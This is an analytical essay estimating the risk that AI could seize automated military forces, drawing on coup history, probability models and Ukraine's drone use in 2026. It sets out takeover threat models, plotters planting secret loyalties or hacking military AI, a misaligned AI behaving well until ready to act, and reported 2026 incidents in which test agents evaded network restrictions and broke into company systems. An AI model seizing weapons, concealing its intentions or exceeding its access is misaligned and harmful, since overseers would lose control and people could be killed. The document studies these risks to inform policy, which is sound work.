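Multiplying probabilities can make a danger look too small. Suppose a takeover requires five separate failures, and that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each failure has a 90 percent chance in a careless world and a 10 percent chance in a careful one. An analyst who considers each failure alone will give it 50 percent, and multiplying the five gives about 3 percent. The true figure is about 30 percent, because in a careless world all five failures tend to happen together. Military failures could easily be related like this, since a ministry that lets an AI direct weapons without checks is probably also bad at monitoring it.

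Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes account of the steps before it. In the example, once the first failure has occurred, the chance of the second is 82 percent, not 50. Carlsmith worries that people find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less closely related than they are. He also suspects that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If they give every premise 80 percent, an argument with three steps yields 51 percent and one with ten steps yields 11 percent, even if the danger is the same.

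The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI (2023)* matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, and one of those claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewriting his argument with three premises, and again got about 5 percent. He put little weight on this result because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also warned that an argument with very few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

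Skeptics in the forecasting study argued that extinction would need many things to go wrong. One concerned participant replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival would need many things to go right. Because analysts multiply the probabilities of the steps, whichever outcome they break into more steps is likely to look improbable.

An estimate will also be too low if it leaves out some of the routes to takeover. Suppose an AI has a 0.2 chance of success by taking over networked weapons and, independently, a 0.1 chance by recruiting people. If it could try both, its chance of succeeding by at least one would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. An analyst who considers only weapons would miss nearly a third of that. Carlsmith similarly calls his own estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For instance, someone might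 build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Whether probabilities are better than weights

This model is open to the same criticism as the weighted index, because its probabilities, like the index's weights, are personal judgments. The probabilities may be even less stable than the weights. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent partly with his mood. In the forecasting study, the two groups' final medians differed by a factor of more than 150. By contrast, the two invented experts' disagreement about sustainment changed Force A's index only from 0.39 to 0.75.

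Defenders reply that people can at least challenge probabilities one by one. Carlsmith invited readers who disagreed with his 65 percent for the first premise to substitute their own figure. Someone who is now certain that the AI systems he described will exist by 2070 can raise it to 100 percent and get a total of about 8 percent, without changing the other five numbers. A critic can change a weight just as easily, but no event would show that the right weight for sustainment was 0.3 and not 0.2. By contrast, an exercise in which a team of hackers tries to take over a drone unit provides some evidence about the chance of success.

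The model also shows which disagreements affect the risk estimate most. With high automation in the invented example, raising the chance that a very capable AI makes an attempt from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 2.4 percentage points of risk. Raising a moderately capable AI's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about a third of a point. Officials with those numbers should put more effort into learning whether very capable AI would attempt a takeover than into refining the estimate of a moderately capable AI's chance of success.

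This is an advantage over an index, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. The forecasters spent eight weeks challenging each other's reasoning and hardly changed their forecasts. Some even disagreed about whether the same evidence should raise or lower their concern. If METR had found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, some concerned participants would have worried more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, while others would have worried less because evaluators had caught it. A test that revealed a weakness in an automated army could divide experts in the same way.

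### Starting from past events

Forecasters can make the first guess less arbitrary by using a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the event they are forecasting. Good forecasters often start with how frequently something happened in such a group and then adjust for what is different this time. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected six reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI.

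| Reference class | What he measured | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% |
| | Share of resources the newcomer took | Near 0–50% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources they control | 4.7–50% |
| Earlier inventions | Chance that a threatening one causes extinction | 0.61–6.33% |
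| | Chance that a major one transforms society | 1.25–17.8% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0–0.104% |
| | Forecast share of the economy | 34.3–69.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% |

The chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 came out anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined his estimates. His takeover figures, which ran from 5 to 60 percent, estimate the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. An analyst who entered 20 percent in the formula as a chance of success would confuse a share with a probability. People might also hand over a fifth of their resources willingly, which would not be a takeover.

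Estimates based on past cases still depend on judgment. For species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived, the weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69 percent and the weighted geometric mean is 0.524 percent. The choice of average therefore changes the estimate about thirteenfold. Freitas-Groff set some of the weights by intuition and calls the work rough. At least one of his summary figures looks wrong, because the weighted mean he gives for AI's share of the economy, 30.5 percent, is below the lowest estimate in the range.

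The probability of an event that has never happened is especially hard to estimate. For inventions that might have caused extinction, he used a standard statistical starting assumption under which n harmless cases and no disasters give an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1). The estimate is 4.5 percent with ten threatening inventions and 0.5 percent with a hundred, so it depends heavily on how many inventions someone considers threatening. An analyst who counted automated weapons that had not yet led to an AI takeover would have the same problem.

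Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff partly accepts the objection, but replies that some classes are clearly more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low estimate. In his data, comparing AI with the arrival of humans among other animals gives the most reason to worry.

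None of his six classes covers coups, mutinies or wars, the obvious places to look for past attempts to take power with an army. The success rate of coups could provide a starting value for P(success), at least for an AI no more capable than a human conspirator. The analyst would have to adjust it for automation, because the plotters in past coups needed soldiers to obey them.

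## Which human contribution matters in a coup, a war and a permanent takeover

Which human contribution limits a force most depends on how long the force has to last. Plotters in past coups needed soldiers to obey them, but usually not for long. If a coup succeeds in three days, it hardly matters whether the plotters could have repaired their vehicles the following month. In a war that lasts for months, vehicles break down and ammunition runs out, so someone has to keep replacing both. An AI that wanted to rule permanently without people would also have to replace factories, mines and power stations.

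| Time span | What the force has to do | People who could stop it | Measures that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup (hours or days) | Seize a few key places and keep other units from intervening | Commanders and operators with access to the weapons | Integration, human control, autonomy |
| War (months) | Keep fighting despite losses | Commanders, operators, mechanics, drivers and munitions workers | All five |
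| Permanent rule without people | Replace every machine, including the machines that make machines | Anyone in industry whose work no machine can do | All five, plus the automation of civilian industry |

The time span also changes which of the two invented forces looks more dangerous. Under the minimum rule, an analyst judging the risk of a coup could consider only autonomy, absence of human control and integration, and take the lowest score. Force A would look more dangerous, with a score of 0.8 to Force B's 0.5. For a long war, the analyst would also have to include production and sustainment, which would lower Force A's score to 0.1 and leave Force B, still at 0.5, as the greater concern.

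### How quickly a force runs down

Suppose an invented force loses 5 percent of its working machines each day once people stop maintaining them. The share that still works after t days is:

share = (1 − 0.05)^t

About 86 percent of the machines still work after 3 days, half after 14 days and 1 percent after 90 days. A low sustainment score therefore gives a government almost no protection against a three-day coup, but it would decide the outcome of a three-month war. If the operators of remotely controlled weapons refuse to work, the weapons stop at once, while a mechanics' strike would take two weeks to halve this force.

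The result depends heavily on the daily loss, which a sustainment score doesn't include.

| Daily loss without people | Working after 3 days | After 14 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 87% | 40% |
| 5% | 86% | 49% | 1% |
| 20% | 51% | 4% | Almost none |

Missiles in sealed containers might belong in the top row. The prototype robots that Timothy B. Lee described, which need repair after a few days' use, would go nearer the bottom. Two forces could each depend on people for 90% of their upkeep, yet one might last ten times as long as the other.

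The calculation for Force A has to include the tenth of its upkeep that would continue. If that keeps 100 of its 1,000 drones working, and the other 900 fail at 5 percent a day, about 870 drones work after 3 days, 540 after 14 and 110 after 90. The score of 0.1 describes the fleet well only near the end of the 90 days. Real fleets won't decline so smoothly. A force with a week's fuel might lose very little for seven days and then nearly everything on the eighth.

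In a long war, new machines can make up for the lack of repair. The fleet eventually settles at the size where deliveries equal losses:

settled fleet = machines delivered per day / daily loss rate

A high production score matters little in a war if the trucks that take drones to the front need human drivers. If Force A's factory normally builds 50 drones a day and could build 35 without its workers, and the force loses 5% of its fleet each day, the fleet would settle at 35 / 0.05, or 700 drones, even without repairs. But if only a tenth of the transport continued without drivers, 3.5 drones a day would reach the front and the fleet would shrink to 70.

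Factory tools and power stations generally last longer than drones, but they also wear out. If a tenth of the working tools failed each year and nobody replaced them, 35 percent would still work after ten years and 4 percent after thirty. Other parts of the industrial base, such as unstaffed power grids, could fail much sooner. AI would therefore have to be nearly self-sufficient to rule permanently without people.

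These time spans are linked, because winning a coup could remove the bottlenecks that would have mattered later. An AI that controlled a government after three days could use the government's authority to order mechanics and miners to keep working.

### Small forces that won

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that plotters with AI would not need a fully automated army. A fraction of the forces might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions (several hundred soldiers each) when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. They also cite far smaller coups from Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

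They describe four ways to get a military force without recruiting soldiers. A head of state could have military AI systems designed to put his orders above the law. An AI developer could give the systems a secret loyalty that stays hidden until they receive the order to act. An attacker could hack them. Or someone could secretly build a new force, using AI for design and manufacturing that would otherwise require many people who might reveal the plan. The first three work only if the military has already deployed autonomous systems.

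Forethought writes mainly about human plotters, so its argument does not apply directly to an AI that acts for itself. Forethought does consider that plotters might unknowingly use a misaligned AI, which could later take power from them. A misaligned AI inside a military system would not need to plant a loyalty in the machines or recruit anyone to run them. But it would lack the recognised authority to move troops, which a general has from the start.

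In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tries to explain why small groups sometimes win coups, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. An officer who expects the losing side to go to prison is safest with the side he thinks more likely to win, even if he dislikes it.

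A plotter's main task is therefore to make officers believe that the coup has already succeeded. The AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* describes some ways to do this. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. They occupy important buildings to make the announcement more credible, and everyone hears that nobody is objecting. Plotters can also call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that they have all agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone speaks up. A large majority of the officers might prefer the old government, but they have no safe way to find that out.

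Plotters who seem much stronger can still fail. According to a War on the Rocks review of Singh's book, the leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

These cases need some caution as evidence, because a list of small coups that succeeded leaves out those that failed. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Comparing that with Singh's 471 attempts suggests a success rate of very roughly four in ten, although the two counts cover different periods. An analyst could use this as a starting value for an AI's chance of success, but plotters tend to act when they think their odds are good. The figure is also a poor guide to mature democracies. Forethought argues that coups are rare there because soldiers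 are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

### From soldiers to machines

The 60 soldiers in Dahomey could not have defeated a whole army determined to fight them. A coup by so few people can succeed only if others stand aside. Forethought lists several reasons why they might, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key officers, apparent public support, inertia, and confusion that lasts until it is too late. These would not affect machines in the same way, since an autonomous vehicle doesn't fear prison and wouldn't be swayed by a radio announcement about who is winning.

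Such a vehicle's behavior in a coup depends on its instructions. If it waits for a valid order, it will stay parked during the coup. Davidson thinks the plotters could succeed with only 10 percent of the systems secretly loyal to them if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Inaction seems a likely default, because commanders have good reasons not to let weapons decide which government is legitimate. Forethought wants fully autonomous systems to refuse some orders even when a military leader insists that they are legal, but it expects people to be reluctant to trust machines with that judgment.

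If the 90 percent instead had orders to defend the government, and a working link to someone who could send them, the 10 percent would probably lose. The plotters could not win these machines over with a broadcast, as they might win over frightened officers. Automation removes the soldiers who might refuse to attack, and may also remove those who might decide on their own to resist, but it takes away the plotters' chance to persuade waverers. Whether it helps a coup therefore depends on the machines' instructions, which a count of autonomous weapons does not include.

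The Soviet case supports Forethought's concern. The plotters cancelled the attack because they doubted their own troops, and machines that reliably obeyed would have removed that reason to cancel. The plotters might still have feared how the rest of the army and the public would react afterwards.

As long as many soldiers, police and officials are human, what they expect each other to do will still matter, and an openly artificial ruler may find those expectations harder to shift. An officer who hears that a respected general has taken charge can easily believe that others will go along, but might assume that nobody would accept orders from a rogue AI. That assumption would make resistance safer. An AI would therefore have good reason to act through a human leader or conceal the takeover.

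AI could also create false expectations on a large scale. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, a military has not automated its forces, but most of its personnel use the same AI adviser. Officers hack the adviser and use it to tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support and is already over. The army might score close to zero on autonomy, production and sustainment, but the coup works because people get their information from a single system, which is a form of weak human control.

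Holding power is harder than taking it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were dissatisfied and stopped cooperating. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this by replacing the people who refuse to cooperate. That would require machines that can do the work of civil servants, engineers and farm workers, so his argument about holding power depends on much more automation than his argument about seizing it.

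### Why a share of the force is a poor threshold

A government might be tempted to set a danger threshold such as "no more than 20 percent of our forces may be autonomous". The history of coups suggests that such a figure would not mean much. Let f be the share of a force that an attacker controls, and r the share of the rest that resists in time. If all units are equally strong, the attacker has the advantage when:

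f > r(1 − f)

An attacker with 10 percent of the force has the advantage if less than about 11 percent of the rest resists, while an attacker with a third of the force has it if less than half of the rest resists. So a force that is 10 percent autonomous could be more dangerous than one that is 30 percent autonomous if its other units are slower to respond.

A unit's usefulness also depends on where it is. Imagine a country with 10,000 armed robots, of which 100 guard government buildings in the capital and 6,000 patrol a border 800 kilometers away. The 100 robots are only 1 percent of the force, but they could reach the cabinet before anyone at the border had set off. A national percentage doesn't reflect this difference because it gives each robot the same weight.

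Shared software makes it easier to capture many machines at once. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any one software system. If the whole force runs on one system, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of capturing everything. If the force is split equally between ten systems that fail independently, the chance of capturing at least half of it is about 0.2 percent. On average, the attacker captures a tenth of the machines in both cases, so a measure based on the average would not show the difference.

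Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. In the invented example, using several suppliers greatly reduces the chance of losing half the force, but it raises the chance of losing at least a tenth from 10 percent to 65 percent, because the attacker now has ten systems to try. If a tenth is enough for a coup, having several suppliers helps only if the other nine-tenths are able and ready to respond. Forethought also warns that the systems might not be independent. If one company's AI were far ahead, every supplier might use it to design weapons, and those weapons could share flaws.

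An attacker can also win by blocking units instead of capturing them. Forethought points out that hacking might let someone stop other forces from intervening without controlling them. Crewed units that depend on software are vulnerable too. For example, a battalion whose trucks won't start poses little threat to a coup that lasts only one night. The attacker's chance of blocking units this way depends on its hacking skill.

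A government would learn more about the risk of a coup by mapping a few likely targets, such as the capital and the main command posts. For each target, it could count the armed machines that one actor could direct there within a few hours, and the units outside that actor's control that could arrive in the same time. Forethought makes a related proposal that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The same limit should apply to any single AI system.

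### Ukraine's uncrewed forces in 2026

Ukraine's armed forces now carry out most of their strikes with drones, so they are a useful real case for the five measures. We use them here to examine which people those drones still need, not whether an AI is about to seize them.

Ukrainian drone units struck more than a million verified targets between January and mid-July 2026, according to Defense Ministry figures (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*). Monthly hits nearly doubled, from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June, and the ministry said drones accounted for around 90 percent of the Russian targets struck. In September, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had resigned as defense minister in July, put the share at 95 percent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

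Other official figures are lower. *About 60% of damage on front line is caused by drones*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, quotes the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as attributing about 60 percent of firepower on the front line to drones and 40 percent to artillery. Firepower and targets struck are probably different quantities, since a barrage that pins soldiers in a trench may not hit any verified target. An analyst could put 0.6, 0.9 or 0.95 into an index and cite a senior official for each, but none of these figures measures autonomy.

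In most strikes, a person apparently still chooses the target. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by Business Insider, describes "target lock", a feature of a growing number of Ukrainian drones. The operator chooses a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone can continue to the target without the operator. Some systems can also navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. According to the article, Ukraine does not fight with fully automated weapons, and people remain largely responsible for choosing targets.

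Ukraine has gone further than this in at least one operation. In June 2025, it smuggled drones in trucks to positions near Russian air bases and reported hitting 41 aircraft. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically when they detected their targets. People had still planned the routes and put the drones within reach of the bases. The attack also supports the point about location, because drones launched from a few trucks near the bases did damage that many more drones at the front could not have done.

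An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* does not expect operators to disappear in the short or medium term. He said that if a drone had to fly 200 kilometers by itself, an error could make it a danger to friendly troops or civilians. That risk gives a military that wants to control its weapons a reason to be cautious, but an AI that had captured the drones might worry less about hitting the wrong people.

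Integration is difficult to score. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), another Censor.NET article, reports that DELTA, the military's combat system, records every mission by a ground robot. DELTA therefore has detailed data on what the robots do, but does not necessarily control them. Many of the control links are also separate. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable-guided drones make up 70 percent of the drones used by the National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cable protects the drone from jamming and leaves no radio link to take over, so an AI would have to compromise the operator's equipment or deceive the operator.

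*UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that the number of military units using ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 by early June. The ministry approved about 60 designs in 2025 and around 50 more in the first part of 2026, according to *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026). This variety makes it less likely that one flaw would expose all the robots, unless the designs share radios or software.

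### Robots on the supply run

Sustainment is where Ukraine's automation has grown most visibly. The ministry's figures for ground robots cover missions to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded.

| Month in 2026 | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,664 |
| July | 19,969 |

The total for August was more than 25,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, although that figure may also include combat missions. The ministry had hoped to move as much front-line logistics as possible to robots, and between the start of the year and late August it signed contracts for more than 22,000 of them. The number of missions in July was lower than the number of robots under contract, which suggests that many robots had not yet arrived, had been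 lost or were idle. Counting contracted robots as robots in service would therefore greatly overstate how much a ministry has automated.

A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms under fire, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). If every July mission had carried that much, the robots would have moved between 4,000 and 6,000 tonnes. To turn this into a sustainment score, an analyst would need the total weight of supplies that reached the front and how much of the loading, driving and repair people did, but the mission counts include neither. When a robot carries ammunition for the last few kilometers, a person may have driven the ammunition the first few hundred, and others may operate the robot remotely for its whole trip and repair it afterward.

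Ukraine's official counts of Russian ground robot losses give some idea of how dangerous the work is, but we can't use them in the decay formula without knowing how many robots Russia has in service. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports more than 500 Russian ground robots hit in August alone, or about 16 a day. That would be a loss of 1.6 percent a day if Russia had 1,000 robots in service, and 0.3 percent if it had 5,000.

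By November, Ukraine said it had hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate count since 2022 was only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Since the longer period includes 2026, the two counts must measure different things. The larger one may include damaged robots that Russia later recovered. Ukraine also said the losses were forcing Russia to use troops and armored vehicles for supply runs. If so, Russia can fall back on people and crewed vehicles when it runs out of robots, which an AI without willing human helpers could not do.

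For aerial drones, production may matter more than repair. First-person-view drones, which an operator steers through a video link, made up the largest share of the drones Ukraine contracted in the first half of 2026. Most are built to crash into their targets, so they can't be repaired afterward. At June's rate of about 6,700 hits a day, the force depends on a constant supply of new drones.

LB.ua's *Drone Deal між Україною та США* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defense industry could produce weapons worth $55–60 billion a year but works at 30–40 percent of capacity because the government cannot pay for more. So money currently limits output more than labor does. Neither figure measures how automated the factories are.

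### Who could stop Ukraine's drones

Today the operators are probably the tightest bottleneck in all three time spans. If they left, most drones would have nobody to choose their targets, and the remaining mechanics and factory workers would have little effect on the fighting that day. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces make up 2.5 percent of the army's personnel and score 35 percent of its hits, according to the headline figures in Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. But other units fly drones too, so 2.5 percent is not the share of soldiers who operate them.

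The differences between the time spans would appear if drones chose their own targets.

| Time span | Tightest bottleneck today | Likely next bottleneck if drones chose targets | Figures an analyst would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Operators | Crews who launch the drones, and separate control links | How many ready drones one system could direct, and where they are |
| Months | Operators | Factory workers, drivers and engineers | Stocks, losses, repair hours and factory labor |
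| Permanently | Operators | Workers throughout industry, including foreign suppliers | The people needed at each stage of the supply chain |

The very high share of Ukraine's strikes carried out by drones would overstate the danger of a coup lasting a few days. Many of the drones are at the front, where they could not quickly reach ministers in Kyiv, and separate crews control them. Long-range drones, however, can hit targets hundreds of kilometers away. Forethought wrote in April 2025, correctly at the time, that military systems were neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for a coup by hacking. Ukraine's drones are now widespread, so more of the remaining protection comes from their lack of autonomy and of a common control link.

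To fight a war of several months, an AI would have to replace not only operators but also drivers, factory workers and the people who redesign the weapons. Battlefield technology changes every few months, as UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* notes, so a fleet in perfect repair could become useless once the enemy found a new way to jam it. A sustainment score that counts only fuel and spare parts would miss the redesign work, although this might be among the easier jobs for a capable AI to take over.

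The commanders of two robot units interviewed in News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) stressed that humans remain essential. One added that robots let fewer soldiers coordinate the same work. If each operator directed ten drones instead of one, the force's minimum score would not change, but an AI would have far fewer people to deceive or replace.

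AI is much further from being able to rule permanently without people. Ukraine's drones depend on suppliers that no Ukrainian ministry controls. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, communicates with its operator through a Starlink terminal made by the American company SpaceX. To keep the Hornet flying for decades, an AI would have to keep Starlink's satellites working or redesign the drone to fly without them.

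## How the danger threshold moves with the AI capability assumed

The level of military automation that would be dangerous depends on how capable AI is, so any danger threshold must state the capability it assumes. If the most advanced AI in the world could only recognise tanks in photographs, a country could automate its entire army without any risk of an AI takeover, because no AI could plan one. But if a hostile superintelligence existed, even an unautomated army with rifles and paper maps might not be able to stop it. Similarly, no AI today could keep Starlink's satellites working for decades without people, but a superintelligence might find it easy.

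Accidents are a separate danger, in which machines cause harm that nobody intended but no AI gains lasting power. A fully automated army running on simple software could start a war by mistake, and a government might refuse to build one for that reason alone.

### Three levels of capability

The table combines three levels of AI capability with low and high military automation. The entries are illustrative judgments, not research findings. Expert-level agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves about as well as skilled professionals.

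| AI capability | Military automation | Possible accident | Possible takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow software | Low | An operator approves a strike on a misidentified truck | None |
| Narrow software | High | Many weapons repeat one error before anyone can stop them | None by an AI, though a person could use the force in a coup |
| Expert-level agents | Low | An agent exceeds its task and disables a supply network | Difficult, because the AI would have to deceive or recruit many people |
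| Expert-level agents | High | An agent working on an ordinary task sets off an attack | Possible, by seizing connected weapons |
| Far above human experts | Low | People carry out a plan whose side effects they cannot foresee | Possible, through persuasion, new technology or robots that the AI builds |
| Far above human experts | High | Machines carry out such a plan, and few people could halt it | Quicker, and harder to reverse |

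If the software is narrow, takeover risk stays at zero however much an army automates, but accidents can become much worse. The Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 ran on narrow software. A series of such accidents would suggest that an army had automated too fast, but would be almost no evidence about takeover risk. A clean safety record would not rule out a takeover either, because a misaligned AI might behave well until it was ready to act.

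Automation probably makes the most difference with expert-level agents, since it could turn a difficult takeover into a feasible one.

Some events would be hard to classify. Suppose an agent took control of a drone unit to finish an ordinary task, then locked out the operators so they could not interrupt it. The cause would look like an accident, but if people could not get the drones back, the result would be a small takeover.

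### A smaller chance of very capable AI

The invented example of the probability model, which multiplies the chances of a capability level, an attempt and success, put the chance of very high capability at 0.3. If that chance is only 0.05 and nothing else changes, the risk is:

low automation: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55%

high automation: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.75%

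High automation now multiplies the risk by 3.2, compared with 1.8 under the earlier assumption. The next table adds the cases where very capable AI is impossible and where it is certain.

| Chance of very high capability | Risk, low automation | Risk, high automation | Ratio | Share of the higher risk that automation adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 20 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.55% | 1.75% | 3.2 | 69% |
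| 0.3 | 3.0% | 5.5% | 1.8 | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 16% | 1.6 | 38% |

The total risk rises down the table because a very capable AI is more likely to attempt a takeover and to succeed. The share of that risk added by automation falls because such an AI already has even odds against a force with little automation. But the amount automation adds still grows, from about 1 percentage point to 6. The falling share is therefore no reason for an official who expects very capable AI to think that keeping people in the army has become less worthwhile.

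The official would be right with other numbers. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares might say that a very capable AI would succeed 95 percent of the time against a low-automation force and 97 percent against a highly automated one. Raising the chance of such an AI from 5 to 30 percent would then increase the total risk but reduce automation's contribution to it from 0.92 to 0.79 percentage points.

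To turn the example into a threshold, suppose a government will accept a takeover risk of 1 percent. Let automation run from 0 for the low-automation force to 1 for the highly automated one, and let the risk rise in a straight line between them:

threshold = (accepted risk − risk at 0) / (risk at 1 − risk at 0)

If very capable AI is impossible, the threshold is 1, so even the highly automated force is just acceptable. The threshold falls to 0.71 if the chance of very capable AI is 0.02, and to 0.38 if the chance is 0.05. Once the chance reaches about 0.1, even the low-automation force carries more than 1 percent risk. Limiting automation would then not be enough, and the government would have to make very capable AI less likely to exist or to attempt a takeover.

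Some researchers would choose a figure far above 0.1. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said in lectures in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thought the chance would be roughly 50 percent. Even the last row of the table does not reach that level. With a 0.8 chance of success, the chance of an attempt would have to exceed 0.6, three times the invented figure. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which reproduces the lectures, he says that no quantitative model or reference class can supply such a number, so any figure is someone's subjective opinion.

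### Evidence on unauthorised access

Whether expert-level agents could seize connected weapons depends partly on whether they can reach systems they were not given access to. The evidence on this changed a great deal during 2026.

Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's. No human directed the individual steps, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the Hugging Face intrusion to July 11–13 and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity inside its own systems to July 19. A ministry that took six days to notice an intruder could miss an entire three-day coup, although ministries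 probably monitor their weapons more closely than OpenAI monitored its tests.

The agents were trying to get good test scores, not political power. Christiano and Wiblin describe the hack as following almost the same course as a takeover attempt, but without two important escalations: the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles, and they did not aim to take over completely.

The incident did not involve GPT-6 Astra, a more advanced OpenAI model. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it made Astra the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI explains that "with the right tools and access", such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop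 ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation assumes that access, so it doesn't establish what Astra can reach.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing the difficult task they were given. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. If that result holds outside the laboratory, a more capable model can be less likely to exceed its instructions, whereas the invented example assumes that the chance of an attempt rises with capability. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now regularly recognise when a prompt is part of a test.

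The most recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, covers a much better protected network, where AISI had planted no route for an attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

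The conditions favored the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, that no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or bigger budgets could improve the results.

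### Why this is not access to weapons

None of these cases shows that an AI can take control of weapons. The July agents broke into two companies, and AISI's network imitated a company's network. Military networks may have separate links and security staff on duty at all hours, and some weapons need a person to load or arm them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI deals with, access is the set of channels through which it can act, and permissions are the actions it has authority to take. The 2026 cases show that agents can extend their own access and permissions inside ordinary company networks, but they provide no direct evidence about systems as critical as weapons. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government,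 the European Commission and a British government department. These show that governments are targets too, though disrupting a benefits office is not evidence that an AI could command an air-defense battery.

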